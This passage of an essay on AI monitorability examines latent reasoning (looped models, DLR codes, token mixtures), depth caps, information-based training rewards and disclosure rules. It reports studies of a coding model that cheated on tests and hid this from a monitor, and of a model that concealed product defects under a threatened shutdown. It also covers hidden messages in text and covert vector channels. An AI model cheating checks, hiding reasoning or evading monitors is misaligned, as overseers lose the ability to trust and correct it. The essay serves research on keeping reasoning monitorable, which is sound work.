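Mowshowitz accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline, but thinks the fall is too large for that to be the only cause. From the general trend, he would have expected Astra to have a no-CoT mathematics horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, but the institute measured 30.9. He also notes that reinforcement learning reduced controllability in OpenAI's March study but increased it in Astra. He suggests several possible causes besides looping, including accidental pressure on the chain of thought and pretraining data that now contain many descriptions of how developers monitor it.

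His comparison with the trend is the weakest part of this argument, because it relies on his own estimate of what should have happened and on the one measurement the institute warned might be inflated. The reversal in reinforcement learning is better evidence that something new happened, though it doesn't identify the cause. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI is wrong, because a mistake in training or design would be easier to correct than an unavoidable effect of higher capability.

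The public evidence best supports the view that Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it can do more without writing out its reasoning. This ability could come from better pretraining, greater depth or both, and the published results don't show which. Korbak's claim that architecture played no part therefore goes beyond the evidence OpenAI has released.

A controlled comparison could settle much of this. OpenAI, or another developer with enough computing power, could train three models on the same data:

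1. An ordinary model with 60 layers.
2. A model that runs the same number of layers twice, for a depth of 120.
3. An ordinary model with 120 different layers.

Comparing the second model with the third would test Alexander's argument that only depth matters. Comparing the first with the second would show the effect of looping, but the looped model would probably also predict text better. The developer would therefore need another version of the first model, made wider or trained longer until its perplexity matched the looped model's.

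All the models would then need the same reinforcement learning, and tests of controllability and no-CoT capability before and after it. If the looped model could still do more without a chain of thought than the ordinary model with the same perplexity, architecture would be part of the cause. If the two performed alike, OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger. The developer would also have to compare monitorability at equal lengths of reasoning to find out whether looping changes what a model's written reasoning reveals.

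Models much smaller than Astra would be enough for a first test if they were large enough to need written reasoning on hard problems. The developer should train each version several times, because a difference between single runs could be due to chance.

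## Designs that keep latent reasoning readable

If extra depth turns out to make models like Astra harder to monitor, developers could keep some of the benefit of latent reasoning without hiding all of the model's reasoning. They can restrict the form or number of latent steps, and they can train the model to put more information into the text it still writes.

### A vocabulary of reasoning codes

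Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, replace continuous thoughts with tokens from a new vocabulary of 10,000 codes. (Chang also led the study that edited continuous thoughts.) The model samples these codes one at a time, as it does words, so an overseer can log exactly which ones it used. The method, Discrete Latent Reasoning (DLR), builds the codes from written solutions:

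1. It renders a solution as an image and passes it through the encoder of DeepSeek-OCR2, a model that reads text in images. The encoder compresses up to 2,048 text tokens into at most 256 vectors.
2. It replaces each vector h with the nearest code, the c_k that minimises ‖h + ε − c_k‖, where ε is random noise that helps bring more of the codes into use.
3. It trains a decoder to rebuild the original text from the codes alone.

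The language model then learns to write the codes in place of the solution. Because it samples them, ordinary reinforcement learning works, with the reward

r = r_answer + 0.25 r_process + 0.1 r_format.

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the last rewards correct formatting. The process reward encourages readable codes. The decoder turns the codes into text, and a frozen language model uses the question and this text to produce its own answer. The reward is 1 if that answer is right. Removing the process reward lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 63.3% to 59.6%. But the frozen model could often solve the problem from the question alone, and Chang and colleagues tested the reward's effect on accuracy, not whether it makes the decoded text more truthful.

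The table shows percentage accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. The first four rows use Qwen3-4B and the last uses Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Benchmark | Direct answer | DLR | Written CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 27.4 | 62.2 (6.5) | 83.1 (119.8) |
| GSM-Hard | 9.2 | 19.3 (7.0) | 52.3 (189.4) |
| SVAMP | 69.4 | 72.3 (3.8) | 82.9 (53.7) |
| MultiArith | 86.3 | 97.8 (4.3) | 98.5 (57.6) |
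| MATH-500 | 33.5 | 54.0 (29.5) | 69.4 (310.6) |

DLR uses 10 to 27 times fewer tokens than written reasoning, but scores 21 points lower on GSM8K and 33 points lower on GSM-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers. The comparison favours DLR because only DLR was trained with reinforcement learning. Without that training, it scores 47.4% on GSM8K.

DLR's advantage over continuous thoughts is less certain than the paper suggests. On Llama-3.2-1B, DLR scores 43.4% on GSM8K, while Chang and colleagues list CODI at 13.3%, a figure from another group's reproduction. Shen and colleagues, who developed CODI, reported 55.6% on the same base model.

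### When the decoded text is wrong

DLR's decoder writes fluent solutions with invented details. In a problem about Eliza's overtime pay, it gets the arithmetic right (40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60) but calls her Ethan. It also changes metres to miles, and 45 slices of pizza to 45 people at a party. The correct arithmetic is good evidence that the codes contain the calculation, because the decoder isn't given the question and can't copy numbers from it.

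One of these errors is more serious, although Chang and colleagues call them inconsequential. The problem asks how many years it takes to start earning money from a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to look after, and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The model correctly answers 1. The decoded solution doesn't lead to that answer, because it multiplies the planting cost by the price of a lemon to get $135, then multiplies that by 12.

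The codes may have carried too little information to represent the large number. A choice among 10,000 codes carries about 13 bits, while 2,256,855 takes about 21 bits. The model could still have used the number, since it can attend to the question. So an overseer reading the decoded text would see a wrong calculation that the model probably never made.

DLR trains the model to produce codes that encode a solution, whether or not the model uses them to find the answer, so even a correct decoded solution needs a causal test. The only intervention Chang and colleagues report is cutting the codes short. Stopping after four codes lowered average accuracy by 12.4 points, which shows that the model needs the later codes in some way, but not that it needs the content decoded from them.

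Better tests should be easier to run on these codes than on continuous thoughts. An experimenter could resample a code, or replace it with one that changes a number in the decoded text, and see whether the answer changes to match. But each code covers roughly 18 text tokens on GSM8K, so its meaning probably depends on the codes around it, and changing only one number may take several replacements.

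### Mixtures of ordinary tokens

Latent steps can also be made of existing tokens. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, convert each hidden state h into a mixture of token vectors before feeding it back:

α = softmax(Wᵀh)

z = Σ αᵢ eᵢ

Here W is the output decoder, eᵢ is the vector for token i, and αᵢ is its weight. Soft thinking does the same with an existing model, but doesn't shorten the reasoning. Deng and colleagues train the model to pack two or four written tokens into each mixture. An encoder first reads a written solution and produces a mixture after each short segment. During training, the model has to write the rest of the solution from these mixtures, without seeing the earlier text. It then learns to produce similar mixtures itself.

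The constraint improves accuracy. On GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B, the mixtures scored 52.4% using 12.8 latent steps. Raw hidden states trained the same way scored 41.1%, and written reasoning scored 49.4% using 70.1 tokens. Deng and colleagues think raw hidden states do worse because they differ statistically from the token vectors that the model's first layer learned to process.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the mixtures scored 79.8% on MATH-500 and 19.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 73.8% and 17.7% for written reasoning. Those margins may be inflated because the researchers limited all reasoning to about 4,000 tokens. Written solutions on AIME averaged 4,016 tokens, so the limit must have cut many of them off.

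As with soft thinking, an overseer can log the exact token weights in each mixture. But these weights cover the whole vocabulary and can vary continuously, so a mixture may carry far more information than its few most probable tokens show.

Those top tokens aren't easy to read either. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs, and she uses 7 and sells the other 9 for $2 each. The top tokens of the model's latent steps are a jumble of digits and brackets that includes "9218" and then "18". Someone who already knows that 9 × 2 = 18 may be able to find the calculation there, but Deng and colleagues describe the tokens as unintelligible to humans.

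They also claim that the mixtures follow several solutions at once. They had GPT-5 write alternative solutions to each problem, measured how much weight the latent steps gave to the tokens in each, and found support for three or four solutions on average. However, the alternatives share many tokens. For example, Janet's 9 eggs can be calculated as 16 − 3 − 4 or as 16 − 7, and a state that favours "16" and "9" supports both. *The Illusion of Superposition?* similarly argues that a mixture of "(" and "{", for example, shows uncertainty about punctuation, not two lines of reasoning.

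### Limiting the depth between written steps

A developer can also leave the latent steps unreadable and limit how many the model takes before it has to write text. A looped model would have a maximum number of loops per token, and a continuous-thought model would have to write a text checkpoint after every few thoughts.

Suppose a 32-layer model has to write some text after every three thoughts. This limits its serial depth to 4 × 32 = 128 only if the model can't attend to earlier thoughts. In Coconut, earlier thoughts stay in the sequence, so the first layer at any later position can read them directly. The second group of thoughts can therefore continue from the first without using the text in between. After ten groups, the chain is 30 thoughts long and the serial depth is 31 × 32 = 992.

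To make the checkpoint work, the developer would have to block attention to earlier thoughts once the model has written it. The developer would also have to block attention to states computed at the text positions if they carried enough information from those thoughts for later latent steps to continue the chain. The checkpoint would then have to contain everything the model needs later, which would make it more useful to an overseer but also longer. Much of the saving might disappear, as it did with Yang and colleagues' SWITCH, which alternates between text and vectors and wrote only 17% fewer tokens.

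For looped models, a cap on the number of loops might reduce performance only slightly at first, since Ouro already gets worse beyond the four loops it trained with. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a cap preserves monitorability.

A cap also needs a rule for what counts as writing. Sheffield and colleagues count an output as a readable bottleneck only if it meets three conditions:

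- The model originally learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text or code.
- The developer hasn't added outputs without such an origin. This excludes Coconut's vectors, mixtures of tokens and new reasoning tokens.
- The developer hasn't changed the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data, for example by training it to encode its activations as ordinary-looking text.

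They add that training mustn't send gradients back through the output, because small adjustments could then give the output a meaning unrelated to language. DLR's codes wouldn't count as writing under these rules, even though a decoder can translate them. Excluding them seems right, given the lemon tree example.

A model's calculated depth can depend heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates the depth of a model that refines its text over repeated steps. The upper bound is 1.1 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the information passed between steps counts as readable, and 28.6 times if it doesn't.

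### Rewarding informative text

The training method that Bakker and Anwar propose works on the written chain of thought, so it could help with a looped model that still writes one. It tries to increase I(O; Z | X), the mutual information between the chain of thought Z and the output O, given the prompt X. For each prompt, the model samples n chains and outputs. Each pair receives the reward

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [ log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ) ) ],

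where π gives the model's probabilities and |oᵢ| is the output's length. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the bracket equals ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the reward would be zero, since the chain would reveal nothing about what the model was going to do.

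The method ignores differences among the most informative quarter of chains, so training concentrates on the rest. It also limits how much the model's outputs for a given chain can change, because the model could otherwise earn rewards by giving its words private meanings.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. They trained the first, GPT-OSS-120B, to write shorter reasoning. On a set of hard science questions, another model's rating of the reasoning's completeness and legibility fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of this loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

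The second was a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had learned to pass visible tests by cheating and to hide this from a monitor. The table gives percentages.

| | Cheats | Solves the task | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward only | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Reward and limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

The full method cut undetected cheating from about 85% of responses to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Bakker and Anwar say the full method gives a more useful monitor, but the version without the limit scores higher on the g-mean² measure that OpenAI uses (about 0.44 against 0.36). The better argument for the limit is that the model solves more than twice as many tasks with it.

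For the third, they trained a customer-service model on documents that taught it to conceal product defects and then described a monitor that might get it shut down. The model denied defects in 55.6% of relevant conversations, and a monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. After further training, the model denied defects in 24.5% of conversations, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials.

The method also helped with models that the researchers hadn't tampered with. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting unsafe answers rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. However, the method makes reasoning longer, roughly doubling its length in a test on ethical judgements. It isn't clear whether the gains would persist after further training or extend to concealment that arises naturally in stronger models.

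More mutual information doesn't guarantee that a monitor learns what it needs to know. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) splits the total into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

Y is the property the monitor checks, such as whether a program contains a backdoor. Training could raise only the second part, for instance by making the model discuss variable names in detail.

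The method can't replace reasoning text that a model no longer writes. Coconut computes its thoughts without sampling, so all n chains for a prompt would be identical and the reward would always be zero. DLR samples its codes, so the reward would work, but it would make the codes more informative about the output, not easier to read.

### Disclosure and agreed limits

Outsiders can't judge any of these choices if developers keep their architectures secret. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks companies in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) to publish the approximate distribution of serial depth across all their general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Ideally, companies would also report the largest depth among models in real use and the depth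 of models their staff use widely. They could give depth as a multiple of an open model's, and a third party could verify the figures by interviewing staff, without seeing the designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have released a tool that automatically calculates upper bounds on serial depth.

Depth doesn't capture every risk. Redwood Research warns that agents sharing parts of their attention caches could communicate in vectors while adding little depth, and asks companies to disclose such channels too. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report when they train a low-depth model on the outputs of a high-depth one, because this training might pass on skills such as hiding messages in text.

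Companies could instead report what a model can do without a written chain of thought (its no-CoT capability), which is closer to what overseers want to know. Schulz (2025) proposes a safety case with two claims: the model has no dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought, and monitors can detect any that it has with one. The first claim depends directly on no-CoT tests. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how tracking the trend in these capabilities could reveal sudden changes. Even under its slow estimate, models would complete tasks of almost ten minutes without written reasoning by 2030. The UK institute's estimate for Astra was already 30.9 minutes, though this was on competition mathematics and the result may be affected by contamination.

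Current disclosure of monitorability is patchy. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends publishing monitorability results in model cards where appropriate in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps monitors. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported all four.

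Agreed limits could apply to a model's design or to its measured behaviour. A depth limit lets a developer know before training whether a model will comply. According to Sheffield and colleagues, depth has grown slowly in ordinary models, so a limit set somewhat above the trend would mainly affect latent architectures. But it could block a deep model that researchers had learned to read. A limit on measured monitorability would allow that model and would reward developers for building better monitors. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* objects that companies would argue over the test only after spending heavily on a model they badly wanted to release. A depth limit therefore seems easier to enforce, with behavioural tests to catch what it misses.

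The right limit is also an open question. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* cites a definition by Fabien Roger, which counts a model as still reasoning in text if no path that bypasses the text has more than 100,000 "heavy" serial operations. Roger was defining the current approach for a prediction market, not proposing a safe limit. As a cap, it would probably allow models far deeper than today's.

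Efficiency is the main reason developers might refuse. If latent reasoning could match written reasoning with a tenth of the tokens, a company that gave it up would have slower and more expensive models than its competitors. Disclosure would also help rivals, who would learn from a jump in reported depth that a new architecture was working. Redwood Research accepts that companies would have to share some intellectual property, but considers this worthwhile.

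For now, developers seem to give up little by avoiding latent reasoning. DLR saves many tokens but loses accuracy, and Biddulph (2025), in *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, notes that models are easier to train and debug when they reason in English. He expects restraint to become much harder if latent reasoning proves clearly more efficient, so he would prefer laws to be passed before companies have invested in it. He also thinks a law requiring models to explain their decisions would be hard to enforce, because a company could train a latent reasoner to give plausible explanations unrelated to how it made those decisions.

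Biddulph also worries that making continuous thoughts slightly more readable could encourage companies to adopt them. The risk is greatest for designs like DLR, whose decoded text looks much more trustworthy than the tests so far justify.
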